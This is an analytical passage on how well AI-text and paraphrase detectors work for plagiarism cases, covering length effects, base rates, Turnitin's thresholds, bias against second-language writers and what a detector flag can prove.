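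Public competitions have begun to test detectors on text unlike their training data. In PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026* (2026), teams had to submit their programs before seeing the test texts, which the organisers said would include output from new models or text disguised by unfamiliar methods. The language models were also told to imitate a particular human author. On the validation texts, whose sources resemble the training data, a simple classifier based on word counts reached an AUROC of 0.996, while Binoculars reached 0.918. Such near-perfect scores, like Longformer's 99% on SpinBot, are a poor guide to performance on a new tool.

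The competition covers only texts that are either human or AI-written, so it does not test machine-reworded human essays. A suitable test would reword student essays and published papers with several language models and spinners, leave some of those tools out of the training data, and measure recall on text from the omitted tools at a 1% false positive rate. SnapJudge's peer reviews come closest among the studies described here, but they are not student work. These studies also report no results on SpinBot or SpinnerChief for detectors trained on LLM editing, so it is unknown whether one classifier could cover both older and newer tools.

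## How much text does detection need?

Even a classifier trained on output from the right paraphrasing tool can use only the words of the passage. It has to combine many weak clues, and a short passage contains few of them.

### Why evidence grows slowly with length

Suppose that every word adds a number to a passage's score, and that the average number is slightly higher in machine-paraphrased text than in ordinary text. Call the gap between the two averages δ, measured in standard deviations (the typical size of the random variation from word to word). Over n words, the gap between the two totals grows to n × δ. The random variation in the totals grows only to √n, because high and low words partly cancel out. Dividing the first by the second gives

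separation = δ × √n

so a passage must be four times as long to double the separation. The simpler classifiers, which average word vectors, follow the same logic. Spinning moves the average by the same amount at any length, but the averages of short paragraphs vary more to begin with.

The AUROC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. If the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, the AUROC is Φ(separation / √2) and recall at a 1% false positive rate is Φ(separation − 2.33). Here, separation is the distance between the middles of the two curves in standard deviations, and Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point x standard deviations above its middle.

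| Words | Separation | Area under the ROC curve | Recall at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 5% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 9% |
| 300 | 1.73 | 0.89 | 28% |
| 1,000 | 3.16 | 0.99 | 80% |

At 300 words, this detector would miss nearly three quarters of the paraphrased passages, despite its area of 0.89. The number of words needed is ((2.33 + z) / δ)², where z is 0.84 for 80% recall, which gives about 1,000 words here. The detector would need 4,000 words if a gentler paraphrasing tool left half as much evidence in each word, and 250 if a clumsier one left twice as much.

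The formula assumes that each word's evidence is independent, but a writer who uses one rare word tends to use more, and a spinner may replace the same word in the same way ten times. Words that depend on each other add less new evidence. *How Short Is Too Short?* (Janga and Zhan, 2026) corrects for this by dividing the required length by a ratio between 0 and 1. In its simulation, each word's score had a correlation of 0.3 with the previous word's, and the ratio was 0.54. At that ratio, the 1,000 words in the example would become nearly 1,900.

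### Whole articles and single paragraphs

In 2020 Foltýnek and colleagues tested their methods on whole Wikipedia articles and on paragraphs. The best method for articles classified 99.0% of them correctly, and the best for paragraphs classified 83.4% correctly. The table shows four ways of turning a text into numbers, each combined with a support vector machine.

| Method | Whole articles | Paragraphs |
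|---|---|---|
| Paragraph vectors | 99.0% | 52.4% |
| fastText | 97.9% | 83.4% |
| word2vec | 97.4% | 82.3% |
| GloVe | 97.2% | 79.1% |

The paragraph vectors in the first row come from an extra round of training that produces one vector for the whole text, instead of an average of word vectors. This method was the best on articles but close to chance on paragraphs, which Foltýnek and colleagues link to earlier findings that it does badly on short documents. Most of the drop probably came from the settings, though, because Wahle and colleagues later got 83.0% with the same kind of model on the same Wikipedia paragraphs. The other rows, which lose 14 to 18 points, are a better guide to how much worse detection gets on short texts.

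Accuracy falls less from articles to paragraphs than the square-root formula predicts. The test articles had about 20 paragraphs each, so the separation should have been about 4.5 times as large for articles. For fastText, the two accuracies imply that it was only about 2.1 times as large, as if each article held about four paragraphs' worth of evidence. Dependence between the words of an article would explain some of this. Training may also explain some, since the researchers trained on 8,024 articles but 200,767 paragraphs.

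Wahle and colleagues also found that their classifiers did better on longer passages, but they give no breakdown by length. They worked with paragraphs because single sentences provide little context and whole documents take a lot of computing, often for no significant advantage. Extra length could add almost nothing for a model like Longformer on familiar text, since it already scored above 99% on single SpinBot paragraphs. A classifier that knows the tool gets plenty of evidence from each word, but short passages become a problem when the tool is unfamiliar or its changes are subtle.

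### Detectors scored by length

More recent studies measure AI-text detectors at fixed lengths. Janga and Zhan cut human passages from Wikipedia, news and product reviews to between 10 and 200 tokens, and did the same with passages by two small language models. A token is roughly three quarters of an English word. They set a separate threshold for each length so that the detectors flagged about 5% of human passages. The table gives recall for Binoculars and for a simpler detector that measures how probable the words are according to a language model.

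| Tokens | Binoculars | Word probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.5% | 3.7% |
| 50 | 21.6% | 9.7% |
| 100 | 29.3% | 20.8% |
| 200 | 59.1% | 36.3% |

These figures imply that Binoculars' separation grew roughly fivefold between 10 and 200 tokens, close to the 4.5-fold growth that the square-root formula predicts. The match is partly luck, because few of the news articles were long enough for the 200-token test, which changed the mix of texts at that length. Detection rates vary widely by type of text. At 200 tokens, Binoculars caught 85% of the machine-written product reviews and 34% of the Wikipedia-style passages.

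The simpler detector did worse than the formula on short texts. At 10 tokens it flagged a smaller share of machine text than of human text, presumably because a language model has almost no context for scoring the first few words of a text. Janga and Zhan estimate that the detector would need about 1,100 tokens to reach 80% recall, well beyond the lengths they tested.

Short passages also change the false positive rate. Scores of short human texts vary more, so more of them cross a threshold chosen on long texts. If the average score stays the same, a threshold that flags 1% of human passages at one length flags 5.0% at half that length and 12.2% at a quarter. When Janga and Zhan applied a Binoculars threshold from 200 tokens to passages of 10 tokens, it flagged 29.4% of the human ones. The word-probability detector's rate fell instead, to 1.0%, because it scores short passages as less predictable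 and so more human. Setting a separate threshold for each length corrects the false positive rate but doesn't give the detector more evidence. Janga and Zhan therefore add a rule that returns "insufficient evidence" at any length where recall is too low. When they required 80% recall, the rule returned that result at every length they tested.

*Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) found that the texts its detector misclassified were shorter on average than those it classified correctly. The AI texts it missed averaged 177 words, against 243 for those it caught. The human texts it wrongly flagged averaged 221 words, against 421 for those it correctly cleared.

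Detectors show the same decline on student essays. Gehring and Paaßen (2025), in *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education*, cut essays of about 300 words down in steps to 50 words, always at the end of a sentence. All four detectors got worse as the essays got shorter. Ghostbuster, which combines several language models' word probabilities, lost the most and already performed poorly below 250 words. RoBERTa, which Gehring and Paaßen had trained on student essays, lost the least. They classed student-written essays as acceptable even if a language model had rewritten them, so these results don't show how well the detectors would find such rewritten essays.

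However, there is strong evidence that specialised detectors can work on short text. In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026), three detectors reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.993 or more with 200 characters of scientific text, or around 30 words. In the worked example, this corresponds to a δ of nearly 0.6 rather than 0.1. But the researchers trained each detector on text of the same length and from the same collection as the test text.

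Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested commercial detectors on 1,992 human passages and AI counterparts of matching length. They told the AI models to keep the substance and structure of each human passage's argument but not its wording, which comes close to paraphrasing. On product reviews averaging about 80 words, Pangram missed at most 0.5% of the AI versions and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the human ones, while GPTZero missed up to 5% and wrongly flagged 2.4%. On résumés of about 800 words, neither made an error. Below 50 words, Pangram's area under the ROC curve stayed at 0.963 or higher, GPTZero's fell as low as 0.778 for some kinds of text, and Originality.ai did not score some passages.

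These figures are somewhat optimistic because Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each kind of text using the same passages they then scored. Even so, a good product in 2025 needed far less text than the worked example suggests. It is uncertain how well this applies to copied academic prose, since reviews, blogs and novels differ from essays and a plagiarist may ask for lighter changes.

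*Real, Fake, or Manipulated?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the plagiarism case. Its detector sorts news articles into eight categories, one of which is human text that a language model has paraphrased. The detector's mean average precision, where 100 is perfect, generally rose with length. It was 31 at 32 tokens, 43 at 128, 39 at 256 and 52 at 500. This score averages all eight categories, so it does not show how well the detector identified paraphrased text. For the shortest articles, a model trained specially on short text did slightly better than the full system, which averages several models trained on different lengths.

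### Short passages defeat text matching too

Text matching also has trouble with short passages, so it may not catch those the classifier misses. In the clearest case, Turnitin missed a spun paragraph of 298 words in a document of about 3,000 words. In the whole spun articles that Foltýnek and colleagues submitted, Turnitin matched 55.2% of the text on average. At that rate, it would have highlighted about 165 words of the paragraph, or 5.5% of the document. Finding nothing suggests that the software never selected the source for close comparison.

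Foltýnek and colleagues also cite an earlier test by Rogerson and McCarthy, who ran one published paragraph through two paraphrasing tools. Turnitin matched 100% of the original paragraph and 0% of either reworded version.

Longer texts give plagiarism software more chances to find the source. If each spun paragraph had a 30% chance of leading the software to the source, a student who copied one paragraph would have a 70% chance of escaping detection. With five paragraphs from the same source, the chance would be 17%, and with ten, 3%.

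Both tools are weak on short passages, so they tend to miss the same ones. Suppose half of all disguised passages are short and half are long, and the two tools fail independently within each group.

| Passages | Matcher's recall | Classifier's recall | At least one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10% | 10% | 19% |
| Long | 90% | 80% | 98% |
| All | 50% | 45% | 58.5% |

In the bottom row, adding the classifier raises recall by 8.5 points. Assuming from the two separate figures that the tools fail independently overall would predict a gain of 22.5 points, to a combined recall of 72.5%. These numbers are invented, but assuming independence overestimates the combined recall of any two tools that tend to miss the same texts.

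Turnitin also does not combine the evidence from its two checks. According to its guide, the similarity score and the AI writing score are completely independent. A paragraph with a few matched words and a slightly raised AI score might deserve a second look, but each clue is too weak for its own check to flag.

### One reworded paragraph in a long essay

Plagiarists copy and disguise passages more often than whole texts, according to Foltýnek and colleagues. A detector can look for such a passage in two ways, and each has a drawback.

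The first is to score the whole essay at once. If 300 words in an essay of 3,000 are machine-paraphrased, the other 2,700 add random variation but no evidence. In the worked example, the separation falls from 1.73 for the paragraph alone to 0.55 for the essay, and recall at a 1% false positive rate drops from 28% to about 4%.

The second option is to score each 300-word stretch separately. The disguised paragraph is then as easy to distinguish from honest writing as it would be on its own, provided it doesn't straddle two stretches. But an honest essay has ten stretches that could be flagged, so at a 1% false positive rate per stretch, nearly 10% of honest essays would have at least one flag. Keeping the rate to 1% per essay requires a threshold that allows only one false alarm in 1,000 stretches, which lowers recall on the disguised paragraph to about 9%. This is better than scoring the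 whole essay, but still too low to rely on.

Checking excerpts until one is flagged makes a false accusation more likely. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer describes a reader who accused him of using AI because Pangram had labelled a section of about 300 words as entirely AI-written. deBoer says he wrote the whole essay himself, and when he submitted the full text of about 5,000 words, Pangram labelled it entirely human. This is one writer's account of one essay, but an essay of that length contains many possible 300-word excerpts, and an accuser needs only one that is flagged.

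Turnitin's AI check partly follows the second approach. It scores each sentence using the sentence and the text around it, labels sentences above a threshold as AI, and reports the percentage labelled. The check runs only on files with at least 300 words of ordinary prose, not counting lists, headings, tables and references. If the result is between 1% and 19%, the report shows an asterisk instead of a percentage and highlights no text, because Turnitin has found more false positives in that range.

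THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023) reports that, within weeks of the 2023 launch, Turnitin began marking scores below 20% with an asterisk as a warning. It now withholds those percentages altogether. In those first weeks, Turnitin also raised the minimum length from 150 words to 300 because accuracy improves with length. In the worked example, such an increase roughly doubles recall at a 1% false positive rate, from 14% to 28%.

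The 20% rule protects honest students, but it also means that a reworded passage must reach a minimum length before a teacher can see it, and this minimum grows with the essay. The table gives the minimum for two cases. In the first, Turnitin labels every reworded sentence. In the second, it misses as many as the company says it might, when a document scored at 50% could contain as much as 65% AI writing.

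| Essay length | Smallest passage that shows, nothing missed | Smallest passage that shows, with those misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 words | 300 words | 390 words |
| 3,000 words | 600 words | 780 words |
| 10,000 words | 2,000 words | 2,600 words |
| 30,000 words | 6,000 words | 7,800 words |

A student who puts a reworded 300-word paragraph into a 3,000-word essay would therefore get an asterisk at most. In a 30,000-word thesis, the longest document the check accepts, a whole chapter could go unreported. The figures in both columns are also optimistic, because they hold only if the check recognises copied human writing after a language model has reworded it, which AI-text detectors often fail to do.

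One paragraph can easily exceed 20% of a short essay, since a reworded passage of 300 words makes up a third of a 900-word text. But Turnitin warns that results on documents of a few hundred words are mostly "all or nothing", because the model has only one segment to score. It also warns that the model may flag a mix of a student's own writing and AI text as entirely AI-generated. The company updated its English model in October 2026 to find the boundaries between the two more accurately, but its guide still includes the warning.

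## How many innocent writers would be flagged

Turnitin withholds AI scores below 20% because it would rather miss some AI writing than accuse an honest student. Every detector has to trade one of these errors against the other. The number of innocent writers a detector still flags depends heavily on how rare machine-paraphrased text is among the essays it checks, which tests of classifiers usually leave out.

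### From a balanced test to a pile of essays

Researchers tend to test classifiers on about as many paraphrased passages as original ones, as Wahle and colleagues did. If a classifier is right 75% of the time on both kinds of passage, then about 75% of the passages it flags in such a test are paraphrased. Real essays contain far more original passages than paraphrased ones, so the same classifier makes many more false accusations for each correct one.

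Suppose a university checks 10,000 passages, of which 200 (2%) are machine-paraphrased. Longformer scored 99.8% on student theses paraphrased with SpinBot and about 75% on theses paraphrased with SpinnerChief's stronger setting. The table uses these scores as the accuracy on both paraphrased and unparaphrased passages. It also includes two AI-text detectors at a 1% false positive rate, with the recall that Perrone and Romano measured on reworded human text. The last column repeats the calculation with 10% of passages machine-paraphrased.

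| Classifier | Paraphrased passages flagged, of 200 | Innocent passages flagged, of 9,800 | Share of flags that are right | Same share at a 10% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.8% accurate on both kinds | 200 | 20 | 91% | 98% |
| 75% accurate on both kinds | 150 | 2,450 | 6% | 25% |
| Recall 15.1%, false positives 1% | 30 | 98 | 24% | 63% |
| Recall 30.8%, false positives 1% | 62 | 98 | 39% | 77% |

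The 75% classifier catches most of the spun passages, but about 94% of its flags fall on innocent ones. A short formula covers every row:

odds that a flag is right = odds that a passage is paraphrased × (recall / false positive rate)

With 200 paraphrased passages and 9,800 innocent ones, the odds that a given passage is paraphrased are 1 to 49. A classifier must therefore be at least 49 times as likely to flag a paraphrased passage as an innocent one for at least half of its flags to be correct.

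The same arithmetic applies to a single score. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) gives the example of an instructor whose detector returns "98% AI-generated." If the detector was trained on equal numbers of human and machine texts, and its probabilities are accurate for such a mix, then 98% means odds of 49 to 1 that the text is machine-written. If only 2% of the texts the instructor receives are machine-written, the starting odds are 1 to 49. Multiplying the two gives even odds, so the probability that this text is machine-written is 50%.

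The second row probably makes Longformer look worse than it is, because its errors on SpinnerChief text seem to have been mostly misses. Suppose it flagged no more originals than in the SpinBot test, at most 0.26% of them on Wikipedia text. Its published score of 67% for Wikipedia at the stronger setting then implies that it caught about 35% of the spun paragraphs, or about 40% if that score is F1-macro rather than accuracy. In the pile of 10,000, that would mean 70 to 80 correct flags and up to 25 wrong ones, so about three quarters or more of its flags would be right. Its accuracy on a balanced test would be 67% to 70%, lower than that of the classifier whose flags are right 6% of the time.

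### Estimating the base rate

No university knows how many of its passages are machine-paraphrased, but it can estimate the share from the flags themselves, provided that it knows the classifier's error rates:

base rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

If a classifier with 30.8% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags 1.6% of all passages, the estimated base rate of machine-paraphrasing is (1.6 − 1) / (30.8 − 1), or about 2%. When machine-paraphrasing is rare, a small error in the false positive rate changes this estimate a lot. If the true false positive rate were 1.3%, the estimate would be only 1%.

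In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) applied a much more elaborate version of this correction to 5.1 million web pages. They estimated how often their detectors raise false alarms by using pages from before 2022, which should contain almost no AI text. Without the correction, one detector's flags would have meant that the web had a substantial amount of AI text before commercial language models existed. After correcting, they estimate that 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The correction gives a reliable rate for a population, but it doesn't identify which flagged pages are false alarms.

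Low base rates are not a general argument against detectors, because AI-written text is common in some settings. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran the detector GPTZero on applications to an American master's programme in public policy. It labelled 29.4% of the essays from 2025 as AI-written with high confidence. In the three cycles before applicants could have used ChatGPT, it labelled between 0.1% and 0.3% that way. If that error rate still held in 2025, only about one flag in a hundred was wrong.

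That search covered AI writing in general. Disguised copying requires a student to take someone else's text as well as use a machine, so it is presumably rarer, but none of these studies measures how common it is. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026) proposes that detector reports state the base rate they assume and the resulting probability of a violation. Its example report gives an estimated probability of 0.38, with a warning that the estimate is poorly calibrated for short texts. A teacher would be less likely to misread this than "AI detected".

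### Checking a thesis forty times

A thesis of 12,000 words contains 40 passages of 300 words. If a classifier flags 1% of innocent passages and its errors are independent, the chance that an honest thesis gets no flags is 0.99^40, or 67%. The other 33% would have at least one flag, so a university checking 1,000 honest theses would have to look into about 330 of them.

Keeping the false-alarm rate at 1% per thesis would require a threshold that falsely flags only one passage in 4,000, which would lower recall. Alternatively, the university could ignore any thesis with fewer than three flags. Under the same assumptions, 6% of honest theses would have two or more flags and 0.75% would have three or more. But a student who disguised only a paragraph or two would then escape detection, and catching such students was the main reason for adding the classifier.

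Isley and colleagues' data allow a rare check of the independence assumption, because each applicant wrote five essays of 250 to 500 words. The table covers essays submitted before applicants could have used ChatGPT much, so almost every flag is a mistake. An essay counts as flagged if the detector classified it as AI-written or mixed, at any confidence level.

| Detector and year | Essays wrongly flagged | Applicants with at least one flag, if errors are independent | Applicants with at least one flag, observed |
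|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero, 2020 | 1.4% | 6.8% | 6.4% |
| GPTZero, 2021 | 1.0% | 4.9% | 4.7% |
| GPTZero, 2022 | 1.6% | 7.7% | 6.8% |
| Pangram, 2020 | 1.4% | 6.8% | 6.3% |
| Pangram, 2021 | 1.6% | 7.7% | 7.2% |
| Pangram, 2022 | 2.8% | 13.2% | 11.9% |

The observed figures are close to those expected if errors were independent, but always slightly lower, so wrong flags evidently cluster a little on the same writers. The 40 passages of a thesis share a subject as well as an author, so their errors probably cluster more than those in five essays on different topics. Fewer than 33% of honest students would then be flagged, but those students would get several flags each, and an examiner could easily mistake four flags for four independent pieces of evidence.

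### When either alarm counts, and when both must

Under the proposal to run a classifier alongside text matching, either tool may flag a passage. If the two flag innocent passages independently, at rates a and b, together they flag a share a + b − ab of those passages. If the university acts only when both tools flag a passage, the share falls to ab.

Matchers make errors too. Wahle and colleagues noted that Turnitin and PlagScan often reported random matches. Suppose a matcher finds 10% of the reworded passages and reports a chance match in 0.5% of the innocent ones. As before, the classifier has 30.8% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and there are 10,000 passages.

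| Rule | Paraphrased passages flagged, of 200 | Innocent passages flagged, of 9,800 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matcher alone | 20 | 49 | 29% |
| Classifier alone | 62 | 98 | 39% |
| Either tool | 75 | 147 | 34% |
| Both tools | 6 | fewer than 1 | 93% |

Flagging a passage when either the matcher or the classifier raises an alarm catches the most disguised copying, but it also flags the most innocent passages, 147 in total. A teacher can dismiss each of the matcher's 49 false alarms in a few minutes by opening the source and seeing that the match is a stock phrase or a properly cited quotation. The classifier's 98 are harder to dismiss because there is no source to check.

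Requiring both the matcher and the classifier to flag a passage almost eliminates false accusations, but it also prevents the classifier from catching passages that the matcher misses, the job it was added to do. The classifier could still help a teacher decide which of the matcher's weaker results to read first.

A university might instead flag a passage only when two classifiers agree. If each flags 1% of innocent passages and their errors are independent, both will flag only one innocent passage in 10,000. But two programs that rely on similar clues tend to make the same mistakes. Visokay and colleagues excluded Pangram's commercial detector from their main analysis because its errors were too closely correlated with those of the company's open model, which they were already using.

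Detectors from different developers can also make the same mistakes. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven AI-text detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, a test of English. Schnell reports that the average false positive rate was 61.3% and that all seven detectors flagged the same 18 essays. If the detectors' errors had been independent, that average rate would have produced at most three such essays (0.613^7 × 91). So several detectors may flag the same text only because they respond to the same feature of an honest writer's style.

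### Writers working in a second language

Those 91 essays became the best-known evidence that detectors are unfair to second-language writers. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which includes the study as a chapter, reports that the same detectors were almost perfect on essays by American eighth-graders. The TOEFL essays that every detector got wrong had unusually low perplexity, meaning that a language model could easily predict their wording. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the average false positive rate fell to 11.6%. Simplifying the word choices in the eighth-graders' essays raised their false positive rate.

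A classifier trained on word spinners could wrongly flag students with limited English. Foltýnek and colleagues conceded that the rare or out-of-context words that reveal a spinner also appear in these students' writing. AI-text detectors may instead flag students who keep to a small, safe vocabulary.

Wahle and colleagues tested the second possibility on the 50 theses by English learners at Mendel University. The best simple method scored 83.5% on the theses, compared with 89.6% on Wikipedia and 86.5% on arXiv papers. They had expected a larger drop and concluded that the quality of students' English affects detection only mildly. The transformers' results varied more. Longformer's error rate was 0.19% on the theses and 0.13% on Wikipedia, while BERT's was 5.3% on the theses and 0.15% on Wikipedia.

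These figures are less reassuring about fairness than about detection because they combine missed paraphrases with false accusations. BERT made roughly 450 errors on 8,689 thesis paragraphs, so it wrongly flagged between none and almost 9% of the students' own paragraphs, depending on how many of those errors were false positives. Longformer made so few errors that its false positive rate was at most about 0.3%. Wahle and colleagues also had to convert the theses from PDF files, which may have damaged some text, so the students' English may not explain the whole drop.

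More recent studies of AI-text detectors disagree about the 2023 result. Isley and colleagues contradict it most directly, finding no evidence that GPTZero or Pangram wrongly flagged international applicants, or applicants who had submitted TOEFL or IELTS scores, more often than others. They tested two leading commercial detectors on whole essays by real applicants, so their finding is better evidence than the 2023 test of how the detectors a university could buy today perform. However, the applicants all applied to one competitive programme and probably write better English than many first-year students.

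Turnitin also denies a statistically significant bias against English learners, but acknowledges a "slightly higher-than-comfortable" false positive rate on texts under 300 words. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that the company found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only below that length. It also mentions anecdotal evidence that both people and detectors mistake autistic writing for AI.

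*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 freely available detectors on manuscripts by non-native speakers from a professional editing service. It counted every flag on the 104,752 manuscripts written between 2018 and 2022 as false. False-positive rates ranged from 0.0% for Binoculars to 100% for a detector based on how highly a language model ranks each word. The highest rates are weak evidence about the writers, because the study applied one fixed threshold to all 13 detectors instead of calibrating each. The study also had no comparable manuscripts by native speakers, so it measures how often detectors wrongly flag this group, but not whether they do so more often than for other writers.

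Their comparison of each manuscript with its edited version is more informative. Human editors had corrected and polished the English, and the service forbade them to use AI for rewriting. After editing, FastDetectGPT's false positive rate rose from 25.2% to 31.6%, while the rate for MAGE, a trained classifier, fell from 16.7% to 7.6%. Paying a human editor can therefore make a student more or less likely to be flagged, depending on which detector the university uses.

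Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, argues that no amount of engineering can remove such errors, because an assessor doesn't know how each individual student normally writes. The argument rests on total variation distance, here called D. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that two sources, such as one student and a language model, give to any set of texts. D is 0 if the two write identically and 1 if their texts never overlap. The texts that a detector flags are one such set, so for every student

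false positive rate ≥ recall − D

If D is 0.75 for some student, a detector with 80% recall must flag at least 5% of that student's honest work.

The inequality is correct, but how tightly it limits a detector depends on D. If D is close to 1, the bound allows a false positive rate of almost zero. D is usually larger for longer texts, which give the two sources more room to differ. The low error rates that Isley and colleagues found suggest that the overlap with wholly AI-written essays is small for most applicants. The overlap would be much larger for a single paragraph that a machine had only lightly reworded.

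### Turnitin's one per cent

Turnitin says that its AI detector keeps the false positive rate under 1% for documents with more than 20% AI writing, a claim THE Journal repeated in 2023 in almost the same words. Turnitin's guide explains that the company might flag one in every 100 documents written entirely by people. This doesn't mean that fewer than 1% of the documents scored above 20% are innocent. If 200 of 10,000 essays were AI-written and the detector caught them all, a 1% false positive rate would make 98 of its 298 flags wrong, about a third.

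Turnitin tests each new version on 700,000 academic papers from before ChatGPT's release. This is a good way to measure false alarms, since almost none of the papers can contain chatbot text. The sample is so large that chance could shift a measured rate of 1% by only about 0.02 percentage points. But the company also adjusts its model in response to the results, so the measured rate is partly a target that it tunes the model to meet.

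The test measures whole documents, so it reveals little about single passages. Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?* reports that Turnitin has put its false positive rate for sentences at 4%. At that rate, it would wrongly label an average of four sentences in an honest 100-sentence paper. With four sentences labelled, the paper would score 4% and show only an asterisk, and the test would count it as correctly cleared. A paraphrase check has to judge passages, where such errors matter. Turnitin reported in 2023 that real-world use was giving different results from its laboratory tests.

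Outsiders have had little chance to check the figure. Turnitin declined to let Bloomberg test its service, and the 2023 comparison by Weber-Wulff and colleagues, which included Turnitin, used only 54 texts. The independent evidence on its rivals is better. In Isley and colleagues' data, averaged over the three cycles before ChatGPT could have affected the essays, GPTZero's high-confidence "AI" label wrongly flagged 0.8% of applicants, and Pangram's "AI" label wrongly flagged 0.3%. Each applicant had five essays that could be flagged, and the rates per essay were at most 0.3% for GPTZero and 0.1% for Pangram.

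Both detectors did worse when Isley and colleagues also counted essays labelled "mixed", meaning part human and part AI. Pangram then flagged between 1.4% and 2.8% of the innocent essays. A university looking for reworded passages in a student's own work would need that label, so the better figure for wholly AI-written text is the wrong one to rely on.

Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, found that neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of 306 abstracts from papers published between 2013 and 2015. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of such abstracts would still flag none of the 306 about 5% of the time (0.99^306). The result rules out rates well above 1%, but the sample is too small to distinguish a rate of one in 100 from one in 10,000. That difference matters a lot for a thesis checked as 40 passages, because each passage is another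 chance of a false flag.

Old texts are also a poor guide to how people write now. Pangram flagged 14.9% of abstracts from 2023 to 2025, and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. Pangram's rate was 2.1% in chemistry and 26.6% in theology. Some of these writers surely used AI, but Karr and colleagues could not tell which, so they call the figures flag rates, not false positive rates. Even the old papers may include some machine-paraphrased text, because students had word spinners long before ChatGPT.

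### Honest writers who use paraphrasing tools

A sample of papers from before ChatGPT includes none whose writers drafted the text and then asked a chatbot to improve the English. To create such texts, Karr and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash reword each abstract they studied. Their prompt went further than correcting grammar, asking for better prose that sounded more human and for at least some changes. Pangram flagged 64% of the reworded older abstracts and 80% of the reworded recent ones. GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%, respectively.

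Karr and colleagues present these flags as a risk to honest authors. Someone searching for disguised plagiarism would count the same flags as successes, since a machine did reword a person's text. On the older abstracts, the detector caught 64% of the reworded versions and flagged none of the 306 originals, far better than the open detectors that Perrone and Romano tested. If its false positive rate were 0.1%, such a detector would flag 129 of the 200 paraphrased passages in the pile of 10,000 and about 10 of the others, so 93% of its flags would be correct. If the rate were 1%, which the test can't rule out, 57% would be correct.

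That calculation treats every machine-paraphrased passage as plagiarism. Suppose instead that the pile contains 200 copied passages that a model reworded, 500 passages that students wrote themselves and polished with the same model, and 9,300 that no machine touched. At 64% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, the detector flags 129 copied passages, 322 polished ones and 9 of the rest, so only 28% of the flagged passages are copied. Even a perfect paraphrase classifier would reach only 29%, because it would flag all 700 reworded passages, of which 200 are copied. If copied and honest passages go through the same model with the same prompt, D between them is close to 0, and Garland's inequality then implies that any detector that judges only the wording must flag the honest passages at nearly the same rate as the copied ones.

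According to Turnitin's guide, spelling and grammar corrections from Grammarly do not usually trigger a flag, but text from its paraphrasing feature probably will. The guide also lists text that someone has "paraphrased without developing new ideas" as a possible cause of false positives, which could describe a summary that a student wrote without any tool. Second-language writers have the most to gain from paraphrasing tools, so where teachers allow them, a detector could flag these writers more often even if it has no bias against their unaided English.

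Plagiarists, unlike honest students, also have a reason to use a humanizer, a program that rewords text to get it past detectors. When Karr and colleagues ran their AI rewrites through one, Pangram flagged only 1.5% of the rewrites of the older abstracts, although nobody checked whether the new wording still meant the same thing. If the 200 plagiarists did the same, the detector would catch about three of them and still flag the 322 students who had polished their own work.

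## What a flag proves in a misconduct case

A classifier can correctly flag both a student's own draft polished with a chatbot and a copied article run through the same chatbot, and an examiner can't tell from the wording which is which. Yet Wahle and colleagues ended their paper on word spinners by calling machine-paraphrased text "a strong indicator of deliberate misconduct". A charge of disguised plagiarism also needs evidence that the student copied someone else's work, which a classifier can't supply.

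| What the examiner has to show | What can show it | Does a flag help? |
|---|---|---|
| A machine reworded the passage | Odd substitutions, the file's editing history, the student's own account, a classifier's score | Yes |
| The content came from someone else, without credit | The source | No |
| The rules forbade what the student did | The assignment brief, the AI policy, any declaration the student signed | No |

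Machine paraphrasing, plagiarism and breaking a course rule can each happen without the others. Rewording an uncredited article by hand is plagiarism without a machine. A student who runs their own paragraph through QuillBot in a course that bans it has broken a rule without taking anyone else's work, and a student who rewords a cited source with a permitted tool may have done nothing wrong. The examiner also has to specify the charge, because the defences differ. Early drafts are good evidence against a charge of plagiarism, but not against a charge of using a banned paraphrasing tool.

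The claim was more plausible for the spinners that Wahle and colleagues studied than it is for language models. They cite research in which an "alarming proportion" of students used online tools to disguise other people's text. Spinners also make writing much less clear, so an honest writer had little reason to use one. Someone who submitted "administrator algebras" probably cared more about hiding the old wording than about writing well, though a student with weak English might not have noticed the damage. GPT-3's paraphrases are almost as clear as the originals. Because anyone can benefit from a tool that produces clear prose, detecting its use is much weaker evidence of why someone used it.

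### Honest ways to get a flag

The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) is the ombudsman for student complaints in England and Wales. Its *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) describes a case in which Turnitin gave an international student's assignment a high AI score. In a viva, an oral examination on the work, the student explained that they were writing in a second language and had looked up synonyms on Google. The university claimed that the student had admitted to translating and paraphrasing with AI, but the OIA read the full transcript and found no such admission. Looking up synonyms one at a time can produce much the same wording as light use of a spinner, but a person picks every word.

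Grammarly causes a similar confusion, because the name covers both a grammar checker and a generative paraphrasing feature, and Turnitin expects to flag only the second. A student who says "I used Grammarly" could therefore have fixed some commas or had a language model rewrite the page. An examiner should ask which feature the student used, and on which paragraphs.

Other flagged students wrote in their own language and used a program to translate, or wrote every word themselves and were flagged by mistake. Where the rules allow language tools, honest students are probably flagged most often because they used one to polish a finished draft.

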